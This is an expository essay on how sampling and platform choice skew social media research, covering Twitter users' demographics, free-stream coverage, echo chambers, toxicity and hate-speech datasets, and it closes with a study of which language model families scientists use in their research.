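A person appears in a dataset of tweets only if they have an account, they post about the subject, and Twitter delivers the post to the researcher. Each requirement excludes different people, and researchers can correct for some of these exclusions much better than others.

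*The Digital Divide among Twitter Users and its Implications for Social Research* (Blank, 2016) used a 2013 survey of a random sample of about 2,000 people in Britain. Only 23.4 percent used Twitter, and they were younger, richer and better educated than other internet users, who in turn were younger, richer and better educated than people who were offline. When the survey's groups are combined, people aged 18 to 24 made up about 14 percent of all respondents but 30 percent of Twitter users. People aged 65 and over made up about 21 percent of respondents and 1.6 percent of Twitter users.

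The standard correction is weighting, in which a researcher divides each group's share of the population by its share of the sample and counts each member of the group that many times. Here a young Twitter user would count as a little under half a person, and one over 65 as about 13 people. The survey included 480 Twitter users, so about eight people over 65 would have to represent a fifth of the country.

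A large collection of tweets would solve the problem of small numbers by including many more older users. But weighting also assumes that older people on Twitter think like those who are not, and American data suggest that this can be wrong. Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019) found that 60 percent of adult Twitter users supported or leaned towards the Democrats, compared with 52 percent of all adults. The figures were 63 and 55 percent among those under 50, and 53 and 47 percent among those aged 50 and over. Each age group makes up about half of American adults, so weighting the Twitter users by age would lower their figure from 60 to only about 58 percent, still about six points above the figure for all adults.

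The British evidence offers more support for weighting. Number Cruncher's *We knew social media wasn't representative, but these numbers are incredible* draws on the British Election Study to report that Twitter users in 2015 preferred Labour to the Conservatives by 37 percent to 31, while everyone else preferred the Conservatives by 38 to 31. A forecaster who treated Twitter users as typical would have picked the wrong winner. But Mellon and Prosser, who analysed the survey, attribute the difference to demographics. If they are right, weighting on enough characteristics could have removed most of it.

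Weighting tweets to represent the public requires knowing users' characteristics, which researchers can ask about in a survey but usually can't learn from a tweet. Blank describes one attempt to read users' ages from their profiles that succeeded for 1,470 out of 398,452 users. Gayo-Avello matched the names and counties of about 2,500 users to public records and weighted their tweets by age. This reduced his average error for the 2008 election from 13.10 to 11.61 points, but that was still about twice the error from predicting a repeat of the previous result.

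Switching platforms would not solve the problem. In *Representativeness of social media in Great Britain*, Blank and Lutz examined six platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, and found that none represented the population.

### Who posts

Most people with a Twitter account tweet very little. In Pew's data, the most active tenth of users wrote 80 percent of all tweets from American adults, while the median user tweeted twice a month. Blank reports that over 40 percent of account holders had never tweeted.

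Researchers can easily fix part of this problem by counting each person once, even someone who tweets about a party 500 times. Heavy users may also skew results less than it seems, at least on some questions. Pew found that 61 percent of the most active tenth of users leaned Democratic, compared with 60 percent of other users. But the most active users were much more likely to be women (65 percent, compared with 48 percent) and to tweet about politics.

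People who stay silent are a harder problem. In the month before the survey, 42 percent of the most active tenth of users had tweeted about politics, compared with 13 percent of the rest, or about 16 percent of users overall. Since 22 percent of American adults used Twitter, only 3 or 4 percent of adults had tweeted about politics that month. However a researcher weights those people, their tweets provide no direct evidence about the rest of the public.

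Weighting by age, sex or income would help only if people who choose to speak up held the same views as similar people who don't. That assumption can be far off, as it was for the Pirate Party, which received 34.8 percent of mentions but only 2.1 percent of votes. Its voters may well have been younger than average, but no plausible age correction would explain so large a gap. More likely, its supporters and people interested in it talked about it a great deal.

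### Which tweets the researcher receives

Twitter offered researchers a free stream of tweets that matched chosen keywords, places or users. Twitter said in its documentation that it would leave out some matching tweets once they exceeded 1 percent of all tweets, but it didn't explain there how it chose which ones to omit. The complete stream, called the Firehose, was very expensive.

In *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013) paid for access to the Firehose, Twitter's full feed of public tweets, to compare it with the free stream. For 28 days from December 2011, they collected tweets about Syria from both sources with identical search terms. They received 1,280,344 tweets from the Firehose and 528,592 from the free stream. On an average day, the free stream returned 43.5 percent of the tweets in the Firehose.

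The 1 percent limit doesn't easily explain this. Syria accounted for about 46,000 tweets a day, far less than 1 percent of the hundreds of millions that Twitter users were posting. Whatever the cause, coverage tended to fall when the number of tweets rose, which is a problem for anyone studying a crisis. In an invented example, a topic goes from 10,000 tweets a day to 40,000 while coverage drops from 60 percent to 30. A researcher would see a rise from 6,000 to 12,000 and report that attention had doubled, when it had actually quadrupled.

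Missing tweets would matter less if they were missing at random. To test whether they were, Morstatter and colleagues drew 100 random samples from the Firehose for each of five days, each the same size as that day's free stream. The random samples ranked the ten most common hashtags well, but the free stream often did not, and in some cases its ranking ran opposite to the true one. On an average day, the free stream also identified only about four of the ten users retweeted by the most people. Collecting for longer helped somewhat, as the stream captured 53 of the top 100 users on an average day and 73 over the whole four weeks.

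Demographic weights can't correct this error, because it comes from an undisclosed selection rule, not from who the users are. *When is it Biased?* (2014) found a partial remedy in a separate Twitter feed, the Sample API, which did return a random sample of all tweets. The paper proposed using this feed to detect periods when the larger stream was biased. The feed supplied far fewer tweets on any one topic. At 1 percent, it would have returned about 12,800 of the Syrian tweets instead of half a million, but that is still enough to estimate a percentage to within about a point. For many questions, the small random sample would have been the better choice.

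### What tweets are good for

Most of these problems shrink when a researcher wants to know about the people who tweet. In *Did you consider Twitter's (lack of) representativeness before doing that predictive study?* (Blank and Sutcliffe, 2017), an interview about his study, Blank recommends Twitter for studying elites and how they exert influence. Someone interested in members of parliament can list their accounts and collect everything they post, without guessing at the views of people who aren't on Twitter. The same goes for journalists, as long as the question is what they say in public.

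Even for predicting elections, politicians' own tweets may be more useful than voters'. Gayo-Avello describes a study of about 700 candidates in the 2010 American elections. It predicted 81 percent of winners from facts such as party and incumbency, and 88 percent after adding the candidates' tweets and Twitter connections. He thinks the gain is noticeable but not substantial.

Tweets are also well suited to following fast-moving events. Blank's examples are demonstrations, disasters and sports matches, where an observer on the spot knows something that others don't. A rescuer who wants to know which streets have flooded needs a few accurate witnesses, who don't have to be typical of the town. Twitter's free stream was unusually good for this purpose. Morstatter and colleagues found that it returned 90 percent of tweets tagged with a location, probably because the researchers had searched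 by area. But only about 1.5 percent of tweets in the full stream had such a tag.

Researchers have had some success in forecasting box-office takings from tweets, and Blank suggests this may be because cinema audiences, like Twitter users, are disproportionately young or well off. He would not expect the same success with products that mainly older or poorer people buy.

Another argument for using tweets is that they can track changes in opinion even if Twitter users don't represent the public. If Twitter users are always 8 points more Democratic than the public, their support for the Democrats will still rise and fall with the public's. O'Connor and colleagues found in 2010 that the sentiment of tweets moved with polls of consumer confidence and presidential approval, although not with election polls. But the argument depends on the skew staying constant, and Number Cruncher reports that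 the left-liberal lean of British Twitter users grew substantially between 2015 and 2017. By 2017, according to the Hansard Society's *People who use social media for politics skew Labour and Remain*, Labour voters on Twitter outnumbered Conservative ones by two to one. A researcher using only tweets could not have told how much of that shift reflected a change in the country as a whole.

### How often researchers check

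Researchers can tell whether tweets reflect public opinion only by comparing them with something else, usually a survey. A systematic review published in 2026 examined how often they do this. It searched for studies from 2008 to 2025 that used software to measure public opinion from social media. After full-text review, it excluded 125 studies that neither compared their results with an outside benchmark nor analysed how representative their data were. Of the 56 studies that remained, 48 used Twitter.

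Only 11 of the 56 papers, about 20 percent, calculated a statistic comparing their measure with an outside benchmark such as a survey or poll. Most of the others said that their results broadly agreed with polls but didn't measure the agreement. A more generous count might reach 15 by including four studies that used only election results, which the review puts in a separate category. But the 56 papers were selected for taking the problem seriously. If the 125 excluded papers are added back, the share falls to 11 of 181, or about 6 percent. These figures are approximate because a single reviewer did all the screening and coding, but modest errors would not change the overall result much.

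Practice doesn't seem to have improved with experience. The share of studies that discussed representativeness and related errors rose from 44 percent in 2011–2015 to 80 percent in 2021–2025, but the share that calculated a comparison fell from three in nine to four in 35. The early period includes only nine studies, so the decline may be partly chance, but there is no sign of an increase. Only nine of the 56 studies used demographic weighting.

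None of the 14 studies that relied on deep learning, the technique behind modern language models, calculated such a comparison. A model that classified the sentiment of every tweet correctly would fix the kind of mistake that Gayo-Avello found with McCain's supporters, but it would still cover only the people who tweet. All 11 of the numerical checks concerned elections or political approval. The review found none for subjects such as vaccination, where a health agency might be tempted to use tweets in place of a survey.

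## Echo chambers and hostile speech compared across platforms

Researchers can detect mechanism-level skew only by asking the same question about several platforms, because even a better sample of tweets could not reveal it. They have done this for two common worries about social media, that people hear mostly from those who agree with them and that online arguments turn nasty.

In an echo chamber, people's opinions harden because they keep hearing from others who share them. This requires both a division of opinion and homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people. Researchers need to measure division and homophily separately, because a population can be bitterly divided without echo chambers if opponents constantly talk to each other.

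### Retweets and mentions on Twitter

For *Political Polarization on Twitter*, Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011) collected 252,300 political tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 US congressional elections. They started with the most popular left-wing and right-wing hashtags, #p2 and #tcot, and added others that often appeared alongside them. They then built two networks. The first linked two users if one had retweeted the other, and the second if one had mentioned or replied to the other.

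An algorithm split each network into two clusters using only the pattern of links. To check whether the clusters matched users' politics, two of the researchers read the tweets of 1,000 randomly chosen users and labelled each user left, right or undecidable.

| Network | Cluster | Users | Left (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweets | First | 7,115 | 1.2 | 93.4 |
| Retweets | Second | 11,355 | 80.1 | 8.7 |
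| Mentions | First | 7,021 | 39.5 | 52.2 |
| Mentions | Second | 154 | 9.5 | 85.7 |

The retweets fell into two partisan camps, while almost everyone in the mention network belonged to one mixed cluster. Conover and colleagues found that retweets linked left and right only 3 to 5 percent as often as they would if people ignored politics, while mentions did so 68 to 77 percent as often. Whether a researcher found two echo chambers or one large argument would therefore have depended on whether they collected only retweets or only mentions.

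Conover and colleagues think hashtags help to explain the difference. Anyone could add the left-wing tag #p2 to a tweet, and right-leaning users wrote nearly 30 percent of the tweets that a search for it would return. A progressive who saw one of those tweets was unlikely to retweet it but might well reply. Users who mixed left-wing and right-wing hashtags did exchange more mentions with their opponents, but that is only a correlation, and people who enjoy arguing may do both. If the explanation is right, the result depends on a feature that some platforms lack, since nobody can get into a private WhatsApp group by adding a hashtag to a message.

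The sample was also unusually partisan. Everyone in it had used a political hashtag, and the researchers could identify the politics of all but 8 percent of the users whose tweets they read. Most Americans on Twitter rarely tweet about politics, so the split in the retweets may not apply to them.

The division does appear in other countries. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found polarised networks of political interaction on Twitter in all nine countries it covered, including Canada, Poland and Turkey. People were also more toxic towards the opposing camp than towards their own. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond American politics, but it can't show whether the same is true of platforms other than Twitter.

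### Four platforms and two patterns

Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, looked for echo chambers among more than a million active users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab. Gab is a lightly moderated platform with a design similar to Twitter's.

The researchers first gave each user a leaning between −1 and +1. On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, this was the average political score of the news outlets the user had linked to. A user who shared one article from an outlet with a score of −1 and two from outlets with scores of −0.25 would have a leaning of −0.5. For the vaccine debate on Facebook, they averaged over the posts a user had liked, counting each post from a pro-vaccine page as −1 and each from an anti-vaccine page as +1.

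Next, they compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of that user's contacts. They also simulated the spread of a rumour. It started with one user, who had some chance of passing it to each contact, and the simulation ran until nobody was spreading it. The researchers then averaged the leanings of everyone it had reached.

On Facebook and Twitter, people's leanings closely matched those of their contacts, and the rumours mostly reached people who agreed with whoever had started them. Reddit users formed a single left-leaning community, and Gab users formed a single right-leaning one. On both platforms, a rumour reached much the same kind of audience no matter who started it. Cinelli and colleagues link this contrast to platform design, noting that Reddit users could adjust their feed algorithm, while Facebook and Twitter users could not.

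However, the four datasets differ in more than the platform.

| Platform | Subject | Users | Users with a known leaning (%) | What links two users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Abortion | 7,401 | 95 | One follows the other |
| Facebook | Vaccines | 221,758 | 100 | Both commented on the same post |
| Reddit | Politics forum | 240,455 | 15 | One replied to the other |
| Gab | All subjects | 165,162 | 13 | Both commented on the same post |

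Cinelli and colleagues connected people by replies on Reddit and by follows on Twitter, and this difference could matter a great deal. Conover and colleagues found that, on the same platform and in the same weeks, mentions and replies crossed party lines more than ten times as often as retweets did, relative to chance. Reddit might therefore look more mixed than Twitter even if its users were just as divided as Twitter's.

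Each of the study's Reddit datasets also came from a single forum. If conservatives talk in one forum and liberals in another, a study of either forum will show only one community. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that on Reddit and Gab they may have been looking inside one echo chamber.

Gab works much like Twitter, but its results resembled Reddit's, which is hard to explain by platform design. A simpler explanation is that Gab had almost no left-leaning users for its right-leaning users to separate from.

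To compare the platforms on the same subject, the researchers looked at news consumption on Facebook and Reddit, using the same scores for news outlets. Again, Facebook users split by leaning, while Reddit users formed one group in which even those with more extreme leanings tended to interact with the majority. This is the paper's best evidence that the platforms differ, although the Facebook data covered six years from 2010 and the Reddit data came from one forum in 2017.

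*Identifying and characterizing ideologically homogeneous clusters on Twitter and Parler* (2025) compared discussion of the 2020 US presidential election on Twitter and on Parler, which had few rules about what people could post. It looked for clusters of users who linked to websites with similar biases. These clusters tended to be larger on Parler. On both platforms, their posts received more interactions than posts from other clusters, after adjusting for cluster size.

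### Does Facebook divide people?

A study of an Israeli controversy reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Facebook. Yarchi and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 250,000 contributions about a soldier who had killed a disarmed Palestinian attacker, made on Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp over 16 months. They measured who interacted with whom, which positions people expressed, and what emotions they showed towards the other side.

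The Twitter results matched what most of the literature would predict. People interacted mainly with their own side, expressed more extreme views over time and became more hostile to opponents. Of the three platforms, Facebook had the weakest tendency for people to interact with their own side. According to *Processes of Polarisation across Social Media Platforms* (2019), an account of a conference talk by Christian Baden, one of the researchers, interactions between the camps on Facebook increased. WhatsApp users also interacted mostly with their own side, but the division between the camps decreased over time.

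Facebook was therefore among the most divided platforms in one study and the least divided in another. Neither dataset is a fair sample of Facebook, and the choice of pages may explain part of the contradiction. Cinelli and colleagues' vaccine data came from pages that were for or against vaccines, and people presumably follow such pages because they already agree with them. The Israeli data came from public pages and posts about a case the whole country was discussing, where opponents could easily meet.

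The WhatsApp result is valuable because few researchers have studied private messaging, but it is the least certain. The people in these groups were unusually interested in politics. Very few of them contributed in all four phases of the study, so the decline in polarisation may reflect people joining and leaving more than people changing their minds. On Twitter, by contrast, homophily did increase among users who contributed throughout.

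*Social media fragmentation and polarization in the platformized public sphere*, a review that uses WhatsApp as its main case, argues that findings from Twitter and Facebook can hardly apply to private messaging. On both public platforms, people encounter acquaintances and strangers, and an algorithm selects what they see. WhatsApp mostly connects people who already know each other well, and no algorithm ranks their messages. One would expect these features to make WhatsApp more divided, which fits the Israeli data on who talked to whom but not the decline in polarisation.

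González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) collaborated with Facebook's owner, Meta, on a much larger US study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*. They used aggregated data on 208 million users during the 2020 election. They distinguished the political news that could have appeared in a user's feed, the news that did appear after Facebook's algorithm ranked it, and the news the user engaged with, for example by clicking or sharing.

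They found that liberals and conservatives saw very different news, and that the separation increased at each step. Only conservatives read the news in one substantial part of the platform, which had no liberal equivalent. That part also contained most of the stories that Meta's outside fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

The study measured the separation with a segregation index, which runs from 0 if both groups read the same things to 1 if they read entirely different things. The index is the average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives read, minus the same average for what liberals read. Suppose that a website publishes two articles, one with 90 conservative readers and 10 liberal ones, and the other with 10 conservatives and 90 liberals. The average for conservatives is:

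(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82

The average for liberals is:

(0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18

The index is the difference, 0.64. But a researcher who records only which website people visited will see 100 conservatives and 100 liberals at the same site, and will calculate an index of 0.

In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to *Science*, former Facebook researcher Solomon Messing objects that González-Bailón and colleagues' evidence that the ranking algorithm separates people depends on counting news by website. When they counted that way, the news that appeared in feeds was more segregated than the news that could have appeared. When they counted by individual page, segregation was higher overall but did not rise meaningfully between the two. Messing argues that counting by page is better because a site like YouTube hosts material from both extremes, and averaging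 makes it look moderate. In a longer post, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), he adds that much earlier research also counted by website and so probably understated how segregated people's news is.

González-Bailón and Lazer reply that the overall figure conceals opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in news shared by individual users and pages, but greatly reduced it in news shared in groups. Messing accepts the direction of these effects but considers the increases small. On this evidence, Facebook users' news was highly segregated in 2020, but the claim that the algorithm was responsible is much weaker and holds only for some parts of Facebook.

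Lazer told Northeastern Global News, in *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, that the segregation came substantially from pages and groups and not from what users shared with each other. This makes sense because people's Facebook friends include relatives and old classmates, whose politics they don't choose, but they can follow a political page purely because they like its politics.

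Facebook also changes over time. *Engagement, Content Quality and Ideology over Time on the Facebook URL Dataset* (2024) identified two points at which the ideological gap widened and the quality of the news declined. Engagement rose after the first and fell after the second. The paper discusses a possible connection with two major updates to the feed algorithm. If the updates caused these changes, even a careful study done before an update could be wrong about Facebook afterwards.

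### Three decades of hostile comments

Research on hostility offers the strongest evidence that some findings do apply across platforms. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) analysed about 500 million comments from Facebook, Gab, Reddit, Telegram, Twitter, Usenet, Voat and YouTube. The oldest were written in 1989 on Usenet, a discussion system that predates the web.

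They scored the comments with Perspective, a Google program that estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In almost all of the 25 datasets, longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments. The share fell with length only in Usenet's politics group. When the researchers randomly shuffled the toxicity labels among the comments, the increase nearly always disappeared, so the way they had grouped the conversations did not produce it.

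Avalle and colleagues found that the share of toxic comments generally stayed about level from the beginning of a long conversation to the end. Long conversations are more toxic than short ones, so they must be more toxic from early on, perhaps because divisive subjects attract both more comments and more insults. In the four datasets where the researchers could estimate people's politics, longer conversations had a wider mix of political views.

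Toxic comments didn't seem to drive participants away either. As a conversation continued, a smaller group wrote a larger share of the comments, but this happened in much the same way whether or not the conversation was toxic. The data can't show how many people read a toxic exchange and decided not to join in.

A researcher who had studied only Twitter would have got all of these patterns right but the amount of toxicity wrong, as the datasets of comments about news show.

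| Platform | Toxic share of comments about news (%) |
|---|---|
| Telegram | 2 |
| Facebook | 6 |
| Twitter | 7 |
| YouTube | 7 |
| Reddit | 9 |
| Usenet | 9 |
| Voat | 19 |

Estimates of toxicity based on Twitter would have been roughly right for Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Usenet, but at least three times too high for Telegram and far too low for Voat. Factors other than the platform also contribute to these differences. The Telegram comments came from just four channels, apparently all Italian. Subject matters too, since only 1 percent of comments in Reddit's science forum were toxic. Strictly moderated platforms also remove some abuse before researchers can count it.

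Conversations that mixed positive and negative comments tended to be more toxic on Facebook and Twitter but less toxic on Gab. Avalle and colleagues attribute this difference to Gab's lack of regulation, but that is a guess, because this part of the analysis included only one unregulated platform.

All of these results depend on Perspective, software trained to detect toxicity mostly from recent text. If it makes the same mistake everywhere, it could create a pattern that looks universal. Two other classifiers gave similar results on a separate dataset, which makes this less likely, though all three may still miss sarcasm and inside jokes. The researchers also tested how the results would change if Perspective had missed some toxic comments in the older Usenet posts. Only the result for Usenet's general talk group was sensitive to small error rates.

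Avalle and colleagues suggest that because conversations are so similar across platforms, a toxicity detector trained on one platform may also work on others. Research on hate speech detectors gives several reasons to doubt this.

### Hate speech detectors trained on tweets

To build a detector, researchers collect posts, have people label each one as hateful or not, and train a model to predict the labels from the text. They keep some of the labelled posts out of the training and use them as a test. Precision is the share of the posts the model flags that are actually hateful, and recall is the share of the hateful posts that it flags. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

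F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test posts come from the same collection as the training posts, so a high F1 shows that the detector works on that collection. Whether it works on other posts depends on how the researchers chose the posts in the collection.

Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, found 63 public datasets for training abuse detectors, and 39 of them used tweets. Six used Facebook data, three of them alongside tweets, while Reddit and YouTube appeared in one each. Vidgen and Derczynski give three reasons why relying on Twitter could limit a detector. Tweets are short, so the detector may do worse on long posts. Different people use different platforms and express themselves differently. Platforms also tolerate different kinds of abuse, so the training data for a model built mostly on moderated tweets will contain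 few examples of the explicit threats and slurs common on fringe sites.

The datasets also contain a far higher proportion of abuse than any ordinary platform does. Researchers search for posts likely to be abusive because a random sample would contain hardly any. On average, 36.7 percent of the posts in a dataset were abusive, while Vidgen and Derczynski put the share on platforms at probably less than 1 percent.

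A lower share of abusive posts can by itself sharply reduce a detector's precision. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. In 1,000 posts from an average dataset, it would catch about 330 of the 367 abusive posts and wrongly flag about 32 others, for a precision of 91 percent. In 1,000 posts from a platform where 1 percent are abusive, it would catch nine of the ten abusive posts and wrongly flag about 50 others, for a precision of only 15 percent.

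The best-known example of a skewed dataset is a collection of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, labelled as racist, sexist or neither. It is one of three datasets that dominate the field. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), two users wrote 65 percent of its hate speech. Vidgen and Derczynski cite a breakdown in which two users wrote 70 percent of the sexist tweets and one user wrote 99 percent of the racist ones. *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (2019) attributes the skew to Waseem and Hovy's first manual search, in which they picked out some prolific accounts.

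Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) pointed out in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* that published detectors achieved F1 scores above 93 percent, even though social media companies still found hate speech hard to detect. They examined the two methods with the best reported results on Twitter data. Researchers had divided the tweets into training and test sets at random, so the same prolific users appeared in both. A model could do well by learning how those users wrote, and further tests confirmed that both methods had.

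A hypothetical program shows how much this could inflate a score. It flags every tweet by the two most prolific users and no others, without analyzing the text. If all of their tweets in the dataset are hateful, its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 65 percent, which gives an F1 of 0.79. On a dataset without those two users, its recall would be zero. Real detectors learn more than this, but researchers can't measure how much more by testing them on the original dataset.

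The models learned other accidental associations. "Football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with hate speech in the dataset, so a model trained on it might flag an ordinary complaint about a sports broadcast.

*You Are What You Tweet* (2020) describes how Arango and colleagues repaired the data by adding hateful tweets from another dataset, allowing at most 250 tweets per user in each category, and making sure that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. The original dataset has also shrunk because users and Twitter delete tweets and accounts. For *You Are What You Tweet*, researchers tried to download it again and recovered only about 10,000 tweets, of which six were racist. If one person wrote nearly all of the racist tweets, the loss of a single account could explain this. Much of this standard dataset was gone within about four years, whereas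 fly geneticists can order the same strain for decades.

The faults in Waseem and Hovy's dataset are mostly sample-level, and better sampling of tweets could fix them. Mechanism-level skew is harder to measure, because a detector can fail on a second dataset for reasons unrelated to the platform. Waseem and Hovy counted a tweet as hateful if it used a sexist or racist slur, while another popular dataset has separate labels for hate speech and merely offensive language. A model that had learned the first definition perfectly would still make errors on the second dataset. Most public datasets consist of tweets, so the second dataset may also come from Twitter.

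To isolate the effect of the platform, researchers would need to sample posts from two platforms in the same way and have the same people label them by the same rules. Without these controls, a large drop in a detector's accuracy from one dataset to another doesn't establish that hate speech itself differs between platforms, though it is still useful to anyone planning to use the detector.

### Which findings carried over

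The comparisons that tested the same finding on more than one platform had mixed results.

| Finding | Platforms compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer conversations are more toxic | Eight | Held, except in Usenet's politics group |
| Toxicity stays level during a conversation | Eight | Held |
| Posts from like-minded clusters get more interactions | Twitter, Parler | Held |
| Like-minded clusters are small | Twitter, Parler | Changed in size, with larger clusters on Parler |
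| About 7 percent of comments on news are toxic | Seven | Changed in size, from 2 to 19 percent |
| Conflicting sentiment goes with more toxicity | Facebook, Twitter, Gab | Reversed on Gab |
| Opposing camps move further apart over time | Twitter, Facebook, WhatsApp | Reversed on WhatsApp, and on Facebook for who interacts with whom |

Findings on whether people mix mainly with their own side are hard to summarize in the table. Facebook appeared divided in the study by Cinelli and colleagues but relatively mixed in the Israeli study. Reddit appeared united, but possibly only because each dataset came from a single forum.

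Most of the findings that held across platforms concern what happens within a conversation. All eight platforms in Avalle and colleagues' study let people comment on a post and answer one another, as Usenet already did in 1989. Findings about who meets whom held less consistently, and platforms differ most in the features that connect users. Twitter users can follow strangers, Facebook users connect through mutual friendships, pages and groups, Reddit users gather by subject, and WhatsApp users need to be in the same group to meet. Perlman's rule for mice, that findings about shared features usually transfer, may also apply to platforms.

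This explanation was made after the results were known and rests on a small number of studies, and some comparisons count against relying on affordances alone. Gab resembles Twitter in design, and Voat was an alternative to Reddit with similar forums. Yet Gab's users formed one camp while Twitter's formed two, and comments about news were toxic about twice as often on Voat as on Reddit. Both newer sites attracted people who wanted fewer rules, so the difference probably comes from who joined and what moderators allowed. The contrast Conover and colleagues found between retweets and mentions within Twitter was also as sharp as most of the contrasts between platforms. Researchers who compare retweets on one platform with replies on another may therefore mistake a difference between two actions for a difference between two platforms.

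## Which AI models scientists study

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, did for language models roughly what Yang and colleagues did for social media platforms. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text scientific articles and found 157,446 published between January 2023 and June 2026 that used a language model for research. OpenAI's GPT was still the most common family in 2026, but Alibaba's Qwen, which is mostly open-weight, had almost caught up with it in papers that use several families.

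### Separating use from mention

As with Twitter, a paper can name a model without using it. Dunivin began with a dictionary of 98 model families, which produced possible matches in 339,787 papers. Some of these papers had nothing to do with AI, because model names such as Solar, Falcon and Gemini have other meanings. Others mentioned a model only as background or described someone else's experiment with it.

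Dunivin trained two small classifiers to sort these out. The first judged whether an ambiguous name referred to the AI model. The second judged whether the study itself had used the model, so "we evaluated GPT-4" would count and "earlier work evaluated GPT-4" would not. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled 1,500 training passages for each task, after Dunivin had compared its labels with human ones on 150 passages per task and found good agreement. Dunivin replaced the model's name with a placeholder so that both classifiers had to rely on the surrounding text.

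A third classifier removed statements in which authors disclose using AI, often to improve their English with ChatGPT. Without this step, thousands of papers would have appeared to study ChatGPT or use it as a research instrument, when their authors had used it only for copy editing or assistance.

The second classifier agreed with DeepSeek's labels on 89 percent of passages. Dunivin counted a paper as using a model family if even one passage passed, so the more a paper discusses a model without using it, the more likely it is to be counted by mistake. If, hypothetically, the classifier wrongly accepted one background mention in ten, and its mistakes were independent, a paper with five such mentions would be counted 41 percent of the time. Errors of this kind would make papers appear to use more families than they do, and would inflate the counts most for the families that people discuss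 most.

### One family or several

About 40 percent of the papers used a single model family, and the rest used two or more. Dunivin analyses the two groups separately because a model's presence means something different in each. Someone testing many models will include Qwen because readers expect to see it. Someone who needs one model to sort medical records or label survey answers has to choose, so that choice is better evidence of what researchers find convenient. The division is crude, as Dunivin acknowledges, because a paper that compares five Qwen models counts as a single-family paper.

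These are the shares for January to June 2026, from 16,125 single-family papers and 29,000 multi-family ones:

| Model family | Single-family papers (%) | Multi-family papers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen | 22.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama | 8.6 | 41.3 |
| Gemini | 6.2 | 32.9 |
| Claude | 4.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 0.8 | 12.1 |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0 | 87.2 |

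Among papers that tested a single model family, GPT's share was 80.9 percent in 2023 and has since fallen by almost half. Researchers have also become more likely to test several families. Single-family papers fell from 55.1 percent of all papers in 2023 to 35.7 percent in 2026, when the average multi-family paper used about 3.5 families. By contrast, about 83 percent of the social media papers used a single platform, so AI researchers have many more opportunities than Twitter researchers had to notice that a result holds for only one system.

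Adding a model to a study can be easy. A researcher who has written a test for GPT can often run the same questions on Claude or Qwen within a day, whereas researchers studying Twitter who wanted to add Facebook needed data that the company wouldn't release.

But half of the single-family papers that used open weights studied Qwen. This matters because at least one striking training result held for Qwen and not for other families. The usual choice has also changed quickly. Llama appeared in 58.7 percent of multi-family papers in 2024 and in 41.3 percent in 2026. Readers should therefore check the date of any claim about "open models", since it may well rest on Llama if the paper is from 2024 and on Qwen if it is from 2026.

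### Qwen and Chinese institutions

To find out who was choosing open-weight models, Dunivin looked at where each single-family paper's first and last authors worked, but could determine this for only 48,129 papers. Among those, the open-weight share rose from 12.8 percent in 2023 to 35.8 percent in 2026, well below the 44.0 percent for all single-family papers that year.

The two figures for 2026 differ mainly because of missing data. The affiliation database had a usable country for only 39.5 percent of that year's single-family Qwen papers, so most of them dropped out of the subset. The 44.0 percent figure is the better estimate of how common open-weight models are, while the subset is useful for comparing groups of authors.

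After adjusting for publication date and research area, Dunivin estimated how often each group chose each type of model in 2026:

| Authors | Chinese open-weight family (%) | Other open-weight family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1 | 15.0 |
| No apparent link to China | 9.2 | 18.5 |

About five-sixths of the Chinese open-weight models that researchers chose were Qwen models. Researchers at Chinese institutions were four times as likely to choose a Chinese open-weight family as researchers with no apparent link to China. They were slightly less likely to choose an open-weight family from elsewhere, such as Llama.

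Dunivin concludes that the growth of open-weight models is not a general turn towards open science. If Chinese researchers were choosing openness for its own sake, they should also use more non-Chinese open models. This argument is plausible but not conclusive. A researcher in Shanghai who insists on open weights but studies only one model family may pick Qwen because it handles Chinese well. Dunivin says the data can't separate the effects of performance, price, language, access and institutional support.

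Papers linked to China account for only part of the growth. The open-weight share in the subset rose by 23.1 percentage points. Papers from Chinese institutions contributed 10.2 points, papers by authors elsewhere with Chinese names contributed 3.7, and papers with no apparent link to China contributed 9.2. The exact division is uncertain because so many recent Qwen papers are missing. The second group is also approximate, because Dunivin identified it with a program that guesses the origin of names from their spelling.

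The count also lags behind current research. A paper from early 2026 may report experiments from 2025, and the count misses any model family that Dunivin didn't know to include in the dictionary.

### What researchers can do with each model

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) sorted research by what researchers did with the models, which counts of papers don't show. Their report, *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers eight open-weight families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3. They reviewed the most cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract and kept 258 in which the researchers had needed the weights.

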